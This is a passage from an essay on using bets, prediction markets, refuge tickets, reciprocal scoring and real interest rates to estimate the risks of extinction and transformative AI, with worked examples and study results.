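Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of a moratorium, a 30% chance of a narrow defeat and a 50% chance of a clear defeat. A dollar would be worth 20 cents to her cause after a moratorium, a full dollar after a narrow defeat and 10 cents after a clear defeat. The $20 contract that pays $100 if the moratorium passes is then worth 0.2 × $100 × 0.2 = $4 to her cause, while $20 in cash is worth $7.80. She would do better to bet against the policy she wants. An $80 contract that pays $100 if the moratorium fails is worth $35 to her cause, while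 $80 in cash is worth $31.20.

A second objection is that the price may mislead other people. If many buyers are like the first Alice, they may push the price up towards $40 even though everyone thinks the moratorium has a 20% chance. A journalist who reads the price as a probability would then be wrong by a factor of two. Sellers with enough money could push it back to $20, but the journalist would have no easy way to tell whether they had.

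The bet also rewards the people who bet against Alice for blocking the policy. If she buys 1,000 contracts at $20, the sellers keep her $20,000 if the moratorium fails and lose $80,000 if it passes. This doesn't matter if the sellers have no influence, but a lobbyist could sell her the contracts and then work against the bill. Alice gains an incentive to help the bill pass, but she presumably wanted the moratorium anyway, and she can no longer spend the $20,000 campaigning for it.

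### Betting on near misses

Stuart Armstrong suggested using a proxy event that could occur repeatedly. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, he argues that markets on catastrophes give people too little reason to be accurate. Someone who overestimates the risk gradually loses money, but someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the catastrophe happens, and perhaps not even then.

He therefore favours a market in near misses, an idea he says he had heard before. His examples include a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars that involve nuclear powers, and the rates of nuclear and biotechnology accidents. People survive these events, and they occur often enough that both complacent and alarmist bettors would lose money.

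Repeated bets on near misses can reveal how often they happen, but the market would still leave out how likely one is to become a catastrophe, which nobody gets repeated chances to check. Suppose traders learn that a certain kind of near miss happens once every ten years. If one in a hundred such events would turn into a catastrophe, the risk is 0.1% a year. If only one in ten thousand would, the risk is a hundred times smaller.

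A near miss also has to be serious enough to be evidence about the risk of extinction. One reader of Lermen's proposal offered to bet that deaths caused by AI would exceed 0.001 per 100,000 people by 2050. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 80 deaths. A few accidents with self-driving lorries could settle the bet without making extinction any more likely.

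## Long-dated contracts and prediction markets

A prepaid bet has a single deadline, so its terms can show at most how likely someone thinks extinction is before then. Yudkowsky wanted a market that would estimate the date. In 2007 he came across a poll asking when the Singularity would occur (roughly, when AI would outthink humans and change everything). The poll had no money behind it, and he considered it worthless. An ordinary prediction market would not have been much better, because a plague, a nanotechnological war or an intelligence explosion would probably stop trades from settling. He therefore suggested betting on when this breakdown would occur, that is, the date by which the stakes would be worth nothing.

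In his example, one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects this in 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce a year from 2010 to 2020, and the first pays back two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. If gold keeps its value throughout, each ounce is repaid as two ounces ten years later, which makes the bet a loan at 7.18% a year. The first person's result depends on how many repayments she makes before gold becomes worthless.

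| When gold becomes worthless | Ounces received | Ounces repaid | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first repayment | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| After five repayments | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| After all ten repayments | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The early bettor can be wrong about 2020 by several years and still profit. If she could have earned 4% a year on the gold, she would break even after about seven repayments instead of five.

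In the full market, people who expected an early apocalypse would receive money from people who expected a later one, and would repay it with interest once their chosen date had passed. Yudkowsky saw no way to design the market to separate one kind of apocalypse from another, but he thought someone could ask the traders why they had bet. If the market's date was around 2080, he planned to take as much of what he considered free money as he dared.

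### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson replied that the market would only reproduce interest rates. An interest rate reflects both how much people prefer having things now to having them later and whether they expect to have to keep their promises. These two factors are very hard to separate.

If traders settle on 7.18% a year under Yudkowsky's terms, that rate alone doesn't show how likely they think gold is to fail, because it also depends on the return they would want in a perfectly safe world. If they would want 2% a year, the implied chance that gold will fail is 4.8% a year. If they would want 5%, the implied chance is 2%. If they are just impatient and would want 7.18% anyway, it is zero.

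Yudkowsky wondered whether traders who were actually thinking about the Singularity might produce a different interest rate from the bond market. Hanson liked the idea of markets in very long-term interest rates, but he doubted that anyone could make traders think about a chosen subject, since they would think about whatever they expected to move the price.

The signal is weaker still because some traders, like the old hedonist, expect to die before they have to repay. For a trader who gives himself a 2% chance of dying each year and humanity a 0.1% chance, about 95% of the appeal comes from his own death, unless he cares what his estate will owe. One reader also pointed out that nobody knows what gold would be worth after a Singularity. It might be worthless, or so valuable that the early bettor would owe a fortune.

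Yudkowsky eventually left a comment telling his past self that Hanson was right and that he should move on. John_Maxwell also records that Yudkowsky came to see that the idea wouldn't work, in the LessWrong wiki page *2007 Articles/Summaries*.

### Bets that last for decades

The gold bet requires two people to keep paying each other for 20 years. Long Bets, a service for public wagers run by the Long Now Foundation, avoids the risk of default by taking all the money at the start.

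The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* requires a person to pay $50 to publish a prediction under their real name, with an argument for it. Someone else may then challenge the prediction, and each side stakes at least $200. Bets are always at even odds and last at least two years. The stakes legally count as donations to the foundation, which invests them. When the bet ends, the winner's chosen charity receives the stakes and half of the investment growth. The foundation keeps the other half to run the service. Wired reported the same split in 2002.

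If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Otherwise the foundation decides. If the winner is dead and the original charity no longer exists, the foundation can pick a similar one. These rules solve most of the problems with heirs and judges that private bettors have to solve themselves, although the foundation cannot legally guarantee that the money will go to the charity the winner chose.

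The price of this service is easy to miss because nobody pays it up front. Jeff Kaufman gives an example in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*. Two people stake $1,000 each for ten years, and the fund grows by 7% a year. The winner's charity receives $2,967. If either person had instead invested their $1,000 for charity on their own, it would have grown to $1,967. So betting raises more for a bettor's charity on average than investing only if her chance of winning is above 1,967 / 2,967, or 66%.

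The 2017 essay *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assumes a worse return, guessing that bettors get 3% a year from the foundation's fund, which it calls very conservative, when stocks would have earned them 7%. At those rates, the required chance of winning rises much faster as the bet gets longer.

| Length of bet | Fund earns 7%, host keeps half the growth | Bettors get 3%, stocks earn 7% |
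|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 53% | 54% |
| 10 years | 66% | 73% |
| 18 years | 77% | 99% |
| 30 years | 88% | Impossible, even if certain to win |

A bet lasting 30 years is therefore expensive on either assumption. *Long Term Bets* estimates the host's share at 41% of the stakes in today's money, assuming a 4% real return and 2% inflation. It suggests that a trusted friend could hold and invest the money instead and pass all of it to the winner's charity. Warren Buffett made his own arrangement for the best-known Long Bet, his wager that an S&P 500 index fund would beat hedge funds. He put the original $640,000 into a Treasury bond and later into shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway.

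Even odds also exclude most people who worry about extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% has an unusually high estimate, but she should still refuse to bet on it at even odds, whatever happens to the winnings. The 2017 essay attributes the site's low use to this rule, the poor return, and a lack of upkeep and publicity. After 15 years, the site had only 29 bets, and those still running had about $42,000 at stake, excluding Buffett's.

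The design can still work for bets on AI outcomes that people survive. One $20,000 Long Bet is about whether, by 2029, a computer will have passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Whichever side wins, a charity should still exist to receive the money.

### Why paying a charity does not rescue an extinction bet

In 2008, Joe Keane wagered on Long Bets that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth by 2018, and Nick Damiano took the other side. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Nick Damiano wins 10 year long bet* (2018), the stakes were $1,000. Damiano's winnings would go to Save the Children, and Keane's would "theoretically" go to the National Rifle Association.

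The bet settled smoothly in Damiano's favour. But if Keane had been right, the National Rifle Association would have vanished with everyone else. Naming a charity helps when the winner is dead, rich or uninterested in money, but not after extinction, when nobody is left to benefit.

Keane would have helped his charity more by giving it the money in 2008, when it could have used the donation for up to ten years even if he was right about the collider. Long Bets' tax deduction doesn't change this, since an ordinary donation is also deductible. Damiano could expect to double his donation in every future where charities still existed. As in a prepaid bet, his credence in the disaster mattered only if he would otherwise have donated the money immediately.

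An extinction bet can pay out to a charity if the charity receives the yes side's payout at the start, as PauseAI did in Grilo's bet. Long Bets doesn't allow this because the foundation that runs it holds both stakes until the bet ends.

The donation is also weak evidence that the loser believed the prediction. Keane's stake went to Save the Children, and many people would give to that charity without a bet.

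### What an extinction share is worth

On a prediction market, a yes share pays $1 if an event happens by the deadline, and a no share pays $1 if it doesn't. If yes shares on a candidate winning an election cost 10 cents, people usually read this as a 10% chance of victory. This makes sense because anyone who thinks the chance is higher can profit by buying yes, and anyone who thinks it is lower can profit by buying no. In a market on extinction, neither kind of trader behaves this way.

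A yes share, like the winnings of a plain bet, is worthless to anyone who holds it to the end. Someone might buy one for 10 cents to resell after a frightening headline pushes the price to 15 cents, but then she is betting on how other traders will react, and whoever holds the share last will lose everything they paid for it.

In a market on human extinction, a "no" share pays $1 in every future where a dollar has any use, but only at the deadline. If the deadline is ten years away, the buyer's savings would earn 4% a year, and the market pays no interest on stakes, then a dollar at the deadline is worth 1 / 1.04^10, or about 68 cents today, and he will not pay more than that for a "no" share. Since a "yes" and a "no" share together pay exactly $1, buying "no" at 68 cents is the same as selling "yes" at 32 cents. Nobody gains by pushing the "yes" price below about 32%, even if everyone knows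 that extinction is impossible.

In general, with an interest rate r and T years to run, correcting the price stops being profitable at

1 − 1 / (1 + r)^T.

| Years to the deadline | Lowest price worth correcting to, if savings earn 2% | If savings earn 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 9% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 32% |
| 25 | 39% | 62% |
| 75 | 77% | 95% |

A ten-year market won't necessarily settle at 32%. If nobody wants to hold yes at any price, and nobody will pay more than 68 cents for no, the two sides cannot raise the dollar needed to create a pair of shares. The quoted price can then sit anywhere between zero and 32% for years, and one person spending $20 to make a point might determine where.

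Interest on open positions reduces the problem. If the platform paid 3% a year on the price of a no share while savings earned 4%, a trader could profitably buy no shares until the ten-year yes price fell to about 12%. If it paid the full 4%, he could push the yes price to zero. A trader should check whether the interest covers open positions or only idle cash, and whether the platform can change the rate before the deadline. Full interest removes the reason for the yes price to be too high, but it does not make the price a probability. With no lasting demand for yes shares, the price should fall to about zero even if everyone thinks extinction is 20% likely.

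Play money has an opportunity cost too, because a trader can use the same points on questions that settle next month. If she can grow her points by 20% a year that way, she has no reason to bet down the price of a ten-year extinction question unless it is above 84%.

On forecasting sites that award points for accuracy, with no trading, forecasts of extinction tend instead to be too low. A common scoring method is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome. If she says 20%, she loses points if humanity survives, but nobody will be left to score her if it dies out. A forecaster who cares only about points therefore does best by saying 0%, whatever she believes.

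### Prices on transformative AI

A yes share on transformative AI can pay a living winner, so its price does carry some information. It depends, however, on how useful money will be afterwards as well as on how likely the event is. Let p be the credence that all traders share, and let v be the usefulness of a dollar after transformative AI compared with a dollar in an ordinary future. If the platform pays full interest, the price at which they are willing to hold a yes share is

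p × v / (1 − p + p × v).

If p is 30%, the price is 30 cents only when v is 1. If AI makes a dollar half as useful, the price falls to about 18 cents. If a dollar becomes twice as useful, as it might for someone who needs cash during a rapid upheaval, the price rises to about 46 cents. Traders in three markets priced at 18, 30 and 46 cents could therefore have identical expectations about AI.

A proxy event that settles before money changes much, such as AI doing a software engineer's job, reduces this ambiguity.

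### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson also proposed, in *Refuge Markets*, that people trade tickets to a shelter before a catastrophe, because the tickets would keep their value almost until the end.

He imagined a refuge in a mine, stocked with years of food and power and locked against pandemics. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers would live there, with ten technicians and thirty amateurs. It would open every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a particular period. The organisers would auction tickets years ahead, and people could then trade them in a subsidised market.

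Each refuge would have a matching resort with its own tickets. Some tickets to each would be valid only after a certain event, such as a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia. The price of these resort tickets would rise with the chance of a break. The price of the matching refuge tickets would rise with both that chance and the chance that a disaster would follow in which the refuge saved lives. Comparing the two prices would help separate the chance of a break from the danger it would bring.

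For example, a week at the resort might be worth $1,000 to a buyer. If the ticket costs $100, the implied chance of the break is about 10%, ignoring interest. A week down the mine might be worth only $200 as a holiday. But the buyer may think that a break would bring a 1% chance of disaster during that week, that being in the mine would raise her chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points, and that her life is worth $1 million to her. The protection is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 million = $5,000, which brings the total value of the week to $5,200. Since the ticket has a 10% chance of becoming valid, she should pay $520 for it.

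An observer who knows all the other numbers can work backwards to the 1% chance of disaster. If he wrongly believes the refuge adds only 10 percentage points to her chance of survival, he will conclude the chance of disaster is 5%. If the refuge would save nobody, the ticket is worth $20 whether the chance of disaster is one in a million or one in two.

The tickets therefore work best for disasters that some people can survive, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Hanson suggested tickets to refuges of different strengths, so that the gaps between ticket prices would show how severe a disaster traders expected. This would help with moderate and severe disasters, but not the worst ones. The risk of an AI that tried to kill everyone and could search every mine would have almost no effect on any ticket's price.

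Readers had more practical doubts. One expected the authorities to confiscate the tickets as soon as relations with Russia broke down, and others thought the guards would let in their own families first. Hanson replied that the prices would be informative as long as a ticket had a reasonable chance of being honoured. That is enough for comparing events. If guards would honour one ticket in four after any kind of disaster, every ticket is worth a quarter as much, and the more dangerous event still has the more expensive ticket. But to estimate the actual probability of an event, he would need to know how likely the guards are to honour a ticket.

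The refuge would also have only 60 places a year, since it would hold thirty amateurs at a time and replace them every six months. The richest or most frightened buyers would probably set the price, and they may not be the best judges of risk. Hanson accepted that ticket sales would not cover the refuge's cost, and wanted others to subsidise it for the information and the better chance of human survival.

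### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. The organisers can pay out as soon as the forecasts are in, without waiting for the event, so someone who expects the world to end in five years still has time to spend the prize.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into separate groups. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group and earns more the closer she gets. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce honest answers because, if each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose.

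Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could settle on any of several answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on one of these numbers, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to match her.

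The formal version gives each forecaster the following payoff:

U = −α × (f − θ)² − π × (f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here θ is the true value, f is her forecast and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average of her estimate of the truth and her estimate of what the others will forecast. Since the model assumes each person's information is independent and centred on the truth, her best estimate of both is the same number, and she reports it. A bigger prize makes more effort worthwhile.

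That assumption is crucial for forecasts of extinction. If everyone relies on the same mistaken history or theory, their information is centred on the wrong number. The median will then be wrong even though they agree with each other, report honestly and earn their prizes.

A forecaster who spots the mistake may even earn less by saying so. For example, the prize might be $100 minus $1 times the square of the forecast's distance, in percentage points, from the other group's median. If the true risk is 10% but the other group's median is 1%, a forecaster who reports 1% gets $100, while one who works out and reports the true figure is 9 points away and gets $19.

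Private knowledge creates a similar conflict. Someone with evidence that the other group hasn't seen has a reason to leave it out of their forecast. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams help when the evidence is an obscure article in a foreign language, but they help less when only a few employees of an AI company know it, because each person on the other team then has almost no chance of finding it.

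### The main tests

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery.

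The table gives the median error for each group on a standardised scale. A more negative number means a more accurate forecast.

| Group | Error in the central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

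Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on central forecasts, and both clearly beat the lottery. Ordinary scoring was somewhat better when participants also had to judge how uncertain the outcomes were. This difference matters for extinction because most of the dispute is about the probability of an extreme outcome.

The experiment also differed from a question about extinction in that the superforecasters whom the second group tried to match were themselves competing to predict real outcomes. On extinction, the target group has no outcome to aim at, so its members can only try to match other people in the same position.

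The second study came closer to this. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The organisers paid them according to how close they came to the other team's median. The forecasters were asked what would happen if the government adopted each policy immediately. An ordinary conditional forecast can mislead, because governments are more likely to order masks when deaths are rising, so deaths may look higher with a mask order even if it saves lives. Hanson's tickets would have this problem if people traded them conditional on policies.

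The two teams had no contact but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for their effects in 2020. Some of the ranking agreed with later research. But several studies found weak support for both teams' top single policy, a strict three-week stay-at-home order, perhaps because few governments had tried so strict a version.

Their forecasts of total deaths were much worse. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Other forecasts for 2020 were similarly low, so these teams were not unusually careless. They were skilled and agreed on how the policies ranked, but they shared a large error about the size of the epidemic, which the payment scheme gave them no reason to correct.

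Most participants seemed honest. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

### Using the method on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters with good records on short-term forecasts. It used reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody will be able to settle for a long time.

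Having two kinds of participant makes the payments harder to interpret. An expert may put the risk of extinction at 10% but expect the superforecasters' median to be 1%. If the organisers pay her to predict that median, she should write 1%. They have to ask for her own credence separately, and the payment does not reward her for stating it truthfully.

Her paid answer is still informative. If the experts correctly predict the superforecasters' views and still disagree with them, the experts have not simply misunderstood the other side. If they predict those views badly, discussion between the two groups may resolve some of the disagreement. Neither result shows which group is closer to the true risk.

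Asking experts to predict what other experts will say would bring their paid answers closer to their own beliefs, but experts are also more likely to share blind spots. Organisers can test participants on questions about the next few years and give more weight to those who do well. These tests can reveal that a group is bad at forecasting AI progress or disease outbreaks, but not whether it is right about how often such events would kill everyone, because those forecasts have never been tested against outcomes.

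Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method could be worthwhile even if it only modestly improves plans for the next one to five years, because so many lives are at stake. When making such plans, a government may care less about the exact risk of extinction than about which precaution to fund first, and the COVID-19 teams were better at ranking policies than at predicting the death toll.

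## Why expected extinction or rapid growth should raise interest rates

Hanson objected that the gold bet would only reproduce interest rates. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, long-term real interest rates would be much higher than they were, whether investors expected AI to make humanity rich or to kill everyone. Their November 2023 paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested the argument on more data. They revised it in June 2026 under the title *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

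People save because they expect a dollar to be useful later. Someone who expects to be dead has no use for savings, and someone who expects to be rich would rather spend now, while she is comparatively poor. If enough people expect either outcome, they lend less and try to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

As with Bob's prepaid bet, the risk of extinction affects whether people save or spend, not which investments they choose. Moving money from bonds to shares doesn't protect anyone against extinction, but people can respond to the risk by saving less, which leaves less money to lend.

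### The interest-rate rule

Suppose Alice can save one more dollar this year and receive 1 + r dollars next year, after inflation. A dollar next year is worth less to her than a dollar today for three reasons.

- She is impatient, so she divides its value by 1 + ρ, where ρ is her yearly rate of impatience.
- She expects to be richer. If her spending grows by a fraction g, she divides by (1 + g)^γ. Here γ measures how strongly she wants to smooth her consumption, that is, to avoid being poor in one year and rich in another. If γ is 1, doubling her spending halves the value of an extra dollar. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.
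- Humanity may be extinct. If the yearly chance of this is δ, she multiplies by 1 − δ.

Saving the dollar is just worthwhile when

(1 + r) × (1 − δ) / ((1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ) = 1.

When all the rates are small, this is close to

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ.

If the market rate is lower, people like Alice prefer to spend or borrow, and the rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ of 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is about 3%.

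Economists call the version without δ the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues include the risk of extinction in ρ. In their post, σ means what γ means here, but in their paper it means 1/γ.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, also treat extinction risk as a source of impatience. They argue that acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it, because prevention, like saving, means giving up money now for benefits in later years.

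### Extinction and abundance in numbers

Suppose everyone thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years, with the same risk each year. The yearly chance δ is then 1 − 0.5^(1/30), or about 2.3%, so real rates should be about 2.3 percentage points higher. A 30-year bond at 2% turns $100 into $181. A saver who thinks there is a 50% chance that no one will be alive to collect wants $362 instead, which requires a rate of 4.4%.

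The effect of growth can be much larger. Chow and colleagues use a common definition of explosive growth, 30% a year. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, growth that fast would put the interest rate at about 31%, compared with 3% at ordinary growth of 2%.

That figure assumes that everyone is certain the growth will come, and that it starts now. If everyone instead knew that growth would stay at 2% for 20 years and then jump to 30%, a 30-year bond would yield about 9 percentage points more than usual. If they thought the jump had only a 50% chance, the bond would yield about 2 points more than usual.

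The increase shrinks so much because an extra dollar can't be worth less than nothing. At worst, the saver's money is worthless to her in the half of futures where she is rich, so she asks for twice as much in the other half. She would ask for the same amount if the rich half ended in extinction instead. A 50% chance of abundance within 30 years therefore adds at most 2.3 percentage points to the interest rate, however great the abundance.

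### When uncertainty lowers the rate

People also save in case things go badly, because a dollar is worth more to them when they are poor. If yearly growth varies around its average in a bell curve (strictly, if its logarithm does), the rule becomes

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²V,

where V is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. In ordinary times, the last term is tiny. With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and γ at 1, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points.

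Suppose AI raises expected growth from 2% to 10% a year. If γ is 1, this adds 8 percentage points to the interest rate, and the standard deviation of annual growth would have to rise to about 40 percentage points to cancel it. If γ is 2, the faster growth adds 16 points, but a given standard deviation lowers the rate four times as much, so a standard deviation of about 28 points is enough.

Smaller doubts are enough to cancel the 8-point increase if they concern the average growth rate over the bond's whole life, because errors in that average compound. For a bond lasting T years, the last term is ½γ²Ts², where s is the standard deviation of that average. Over 30 years, with γ at 1, an s of about 7 points cancels the increase. Investors would then have to believe the economy had about a 9% chance of being smaller in 30 years than it is today.

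The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on whether AI could leave people poorer. Chow and colleagues show that in this model, news that makes people richer in some futures and poorer in none always raises the rate. But suppose a worker thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will make her ten times richer and a 10% chance that it will cut her spending to a fifth. With γ at 2, an extra dollar would be worth a hundredth as much to her as a dollar today in the first case and 25 times as much in the second. The average is about 2.5 times as much, so she should save more, even though her expected income is about nine times what it is now.

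A catastrophe with survivors can lower the safe interest rate for the same reason, while one without survivors raises it.

### The historical relation between rates and growth

In the post, Chow and colleagues compared real rates with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher rates usually came before faster growth. They measured real rates with inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their data began in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. On the line fitted to the 10-year data, the American real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponded to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the British rate of −0.2% to growth of 0.7% a year.

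The graph has fewer independent observations than points. The American 10-year series has one point for each year from 1999 to 2012, but covers only two decades that don't overlap. Rates and growth also fell together as populations aged, so a third factor could explain part of the pattern. The authors acknowledge both problems.

They also compared interest rates on ordinary bonds with growth in 39 countries since 1954, without adjusting either for inflation. They consider this weaker evidence because high inflation raises both.

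The 2023 paper contains a better test, using forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years that the survey firm Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters in 89 countries. Chow and colleagues compared the forecasts with real rates, measured both from inflation-linked bonds and from the yields on ordinary bonds minus expected inflation. They adjusted both measures for the risk of government default. The table shows how many percentage points higher the real rate was for each extra percentage point of expected growth. The ranges cover forecasts of consumption and of GDP.

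| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of both | 0.60–0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50–0.99 | 0.23–0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, which supports the claim that higher expected growth raises real interest rates. The estimates based on changes average 0.53, about half the value of γ used in the paper's calculations. Expected growth explains only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, so most movements have some other cause.

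Applying these estimates to transformative AI requires extrapolating far outside the data. The estimates exclude cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, because the measurements were noisy at volatile times. A jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% is 56 times as large as the biggest change included. An average γ of 0.53 would imply that interest rates rise by about 15 points for that jump instead of 28, but nobody knows whether the relation stays the same over such a range.

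Earlier studies found a weak or negative relation between growth and real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, attribute the difference to those studies' use of shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. They report that the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds a positive relation, with both expected and actual growth. The length of the loan matters because a central bank that raises rates to fight inflation slows the economy for a year or two, so high short-term rates can cause low growth even if high expected growth causes high long-term rates.

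None of this proves that expected growth causes the higher rates. The 2023 draft includes a plan to test causation by looking at how rates respond to announcements of valuable patents, but no results.

### Evidence on the risk of death

Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how extinction risk affects interest rates, partly because nobody can measure how that risk has changed. They relied instead on studies of people who learn they will live longer or die sooner.

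When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study, Malawians invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%.

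These results support the first step of the argument, that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. Extinction might have a stronger effect than individual risks, because it would also kill the children for whom many people save. But the participants had direct evidence about their own lives, whereas investors would have to be persuaded by a disputed argument about AI, and then act on it, before it could affect bond prices. The modest changes in spending after a fatal diagnosis are another reason to doubt that the response would be large.

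Research on the Cold War is less helpful because accounts of it conflict. According to the post, people who feared nuclear war more saved less. According to the 2023 paper, a survey of 431 Americans and the American savings rate over time show the opposite, but people saved less in countries where fear was greater. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to extinction, since many people expected to survive a nuclear war and might have wanted savings afterwards.

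### The rates that AI forecasts imply

To compare the bond market with published forecasts, the post uses a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, it has a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. Before it arrives, growth is 1.8% a year. With no chance of transformative AI, the 30-year real rate in this model is 2.8%.

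The main forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when computers would match the human brain's computing power. Her 2022 median date for transformative AI was 2040. Chow and colleagues smoothed her probabilities and then varied them.

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | 3 |
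| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

On Cotra's forecast, the rate would be 5.9%. The actual US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and averaged 0.7% over that year. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021.

The comparison is strong evidence against the shortest timelines. Real rates in the authors' data had never exceeded 5%, so an extra 13 points would be impossible to miss. The evidence against moderate timelines is much weaker. The model's rate is 1.2 points too high even with no chance of transformative AI, which the authors attribute to the model's simplicity. An observed rate of 1.6% could be just the ordinary rate, or it could be an ordinary rate of 0.5% plus the 1.1 points that a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add. To tell these apart, an observer would need to know, to within about a point, what the rate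 would be without the prospect of transformative AI.

Nobody knows precisely what real interest rates would be if investors did not expect extinction or rapid growth. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, attributes a fall of about 5 percentage points in advanced economies' natural rate, the real rate once temporary shocks have passed, to shifts in the supply of and demand for capital. Chow and colleagues expect explosive growth to outweigh such influences. That is reasonable if investors are nearly certain of explosive growth, but a 5-point fall could hide the 3-point rise implied by Cotra's forecast.

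### Long timelines or mistaken markets

Chow and colleagues offer two interpretations of low rates. Investors may have good reasons for thinking that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, in which case other people should move their estimates in that direction. Or investors may be wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can borrow cheaply or try to profit when rates rise.

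They lean towards trusting the market, because investors could make a lot of money by correcting a large mistake. In one of their examples, the economist Armen Alchian noticed after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954 that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% while shares in producers of radioactive metals were flat. The government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium, but some people knew and could have bought shares or tipped off others, whereas nobody has such knowledge of the date of transformative AI.

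One reader of the post doubted that professional traders had estimated the probability of transformative AI, and argued that if they hadn't, prices couldn't reflect their judgement of it. Others replied that AI was already receiving enormous attention, and that traders had a strong incentive to look for important probabilities they had missed. A third view was that some investors might have an estimate for the next five or ten years, but that almost no investors would have one for 30 years ahead. If so, low interest rates are better evidence against transformative AI by 2030 than by 2050.

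A third possibility is that investors expect transformative AI but the rule connecting their expectations to interest rates is wrong. The authors acknowledge that any test of whether a market is right also tests the theory used to interpret its prices. The puzzle remained in March 2026, when the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

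### Whether bond buyers share in the gains

The simple rule treats the economy as one person whose spending grows with national income, but AI could make shareholders rich while workers lose their wages.

Suppose shareholders expect their spending to grow by 11% a year and workers expect theirs to shrink by 1%. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, shareholders would borrow at any rate below about 12%, while workers would lend at any rate above zero. If shareholders can borrow freely, they will bid the rate up. But if lenders won't accept shareholders' expected gains as collateral, workers will compete to buy the few safe bonds available, and the rate could stay close to zero.

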